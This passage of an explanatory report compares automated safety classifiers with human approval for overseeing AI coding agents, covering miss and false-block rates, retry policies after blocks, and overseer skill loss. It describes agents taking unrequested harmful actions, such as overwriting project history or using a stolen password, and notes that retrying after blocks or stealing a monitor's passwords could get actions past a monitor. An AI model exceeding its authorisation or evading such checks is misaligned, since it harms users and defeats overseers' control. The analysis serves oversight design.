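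A monitor that does not recognise a certain kind of harmful action may miss it in all 30,000 of a company's agents, whereas some human watchers might notice it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists ways the damage can then spread, such as an agent saving a wrong result and reusing it later. Restoring the agent to an earlier state does not undo what it has done outside the system.

Evidence from real use favours the classifier. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose the mode themselves, perhaps for different kinds of work, and an AI model graded the harm.

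### Automatic stops with human approval to restart

Much of the delay in an alert system comes from finding a person and waiting for a decision. If the monitor blocks an action before it happens, the harm does not continue during that wait. If nobody answers, the agent stays stopped. In the comparison above, blocking first would raise the number of harmful actions stopped from 75 to as many as 83, provided people do not approve them afterwards.

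The drawback is unnecessary stops. Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents working for its employees. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 harmless actions would stop four times on average and have a 2% chance of finishing without a stop (0.996¹⁰⁰⁰). Someone would have to restart it after each stop.

Anthropic therefore lets the agent look for a safer method after a block. The system asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and if no user is available, it ends the session. In OpenAI's version, when an action is rejected, Codex must likewise find a safer approach or stop and ask. OpenAI says Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with this system than when users approve requests themselves.

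The drawback is that the agent gets another chance. If a monitor has a 17% chance of missing each harmful attempt, an agent that makes three separate attempts has a 43% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.83³). This is a pessimistic case, because most agents probably choose something safer after a block. A plan could allow retries after routine blocks but freeze the agent immediately for something more serious, such as using a stolen password.

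People could come to approve restarts as automatically as they approve commands. Making the decision rarer and larger may help. Users reject only 3% of Claude Code's individual requests but 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. This shows that people will refuse an agent when they have something substantial to judge, but not that they are better at noticing danger, since some may just prefer a different plan.

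### What people still add

Human overseers may have information that a monitor lacks. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the dangerous action but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. The user would know whether they meant "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) to include overwriting the project's history. A dedicated watcher might not know unless they had a list of what the user had authorised or could phone the user.

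Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It also says that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. The experiment with 1,053 testers does not contradict that claim, because few of the testers seem to have checked carefully.

People can also respond when the goal changes or when a problem arises that nobody foresaw. Participants in the browser study often changed their minds about what counted as a correct answer while the agent worked, so a fixed checklist would not have captured what they wanted. Hallsworth gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that an alarm for an American nuclear attack was false. But people who override an alarm can also be wrong, like the hospital staff who delayed emergency calls.

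Another argument for human watchers is that an agent doesn't disable them by stealing a monitor's passwords or finding a weakness in its software. This protection is limited if the watchers see only what the monitor passes on, so they need some access to the original records.

In Anthropic's experiment, people caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, which is little evidence that they provide a useful second opinion. But the commands were clearly dangerous, so people needed little knowledge of the user's wishes to recognise them. A fairer test of what people add would use ambiguous actions and watchers who know the project.

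### Whether overseers lose their skill

As agents do more of the work, people get less practice at doing it themselves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes this point as part of a broader argument that overseeing AI wears down the abilities oversight depends on. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* makes a similar argument about professionals. For example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-written contracts may lose the ability to notice what is missing.

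Programming skill does seem to matter. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The results suggest that using agents a lot doesn't make up for weak programming skills, though only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part.

The evidence that overseers lose skill is weaker, consisting of personal impressions and an analogy. In interviews before the experiment, one participant said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI wrote everything. Hallsworth quotes an Anthropic employee who worried that losing skills would make it harder to use AI safely. He also points to the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control while flying by hand. A better test would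 measure how well the same overseers find equally difficult planted faults before and after a year of supervising agents.

A loss of skill matters more for some triggers than for others. A watcher does not need to be a good programmer to see that an agent has logged in to a machine not on its list. Judging whether a code change is dangerous takes much more expertise. A company could train watchers to recognise the simple triggers and have practising programmers on call for the harder cases.

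Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue and helping them keep their professional skills. The World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without AI, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. If watchers spend one working day in five practising this way, each post needs about 11.7 people instead of 9.3. At ten agents per watcher, the company with 30,000 agents would need 35,000 people instead of 28,000.
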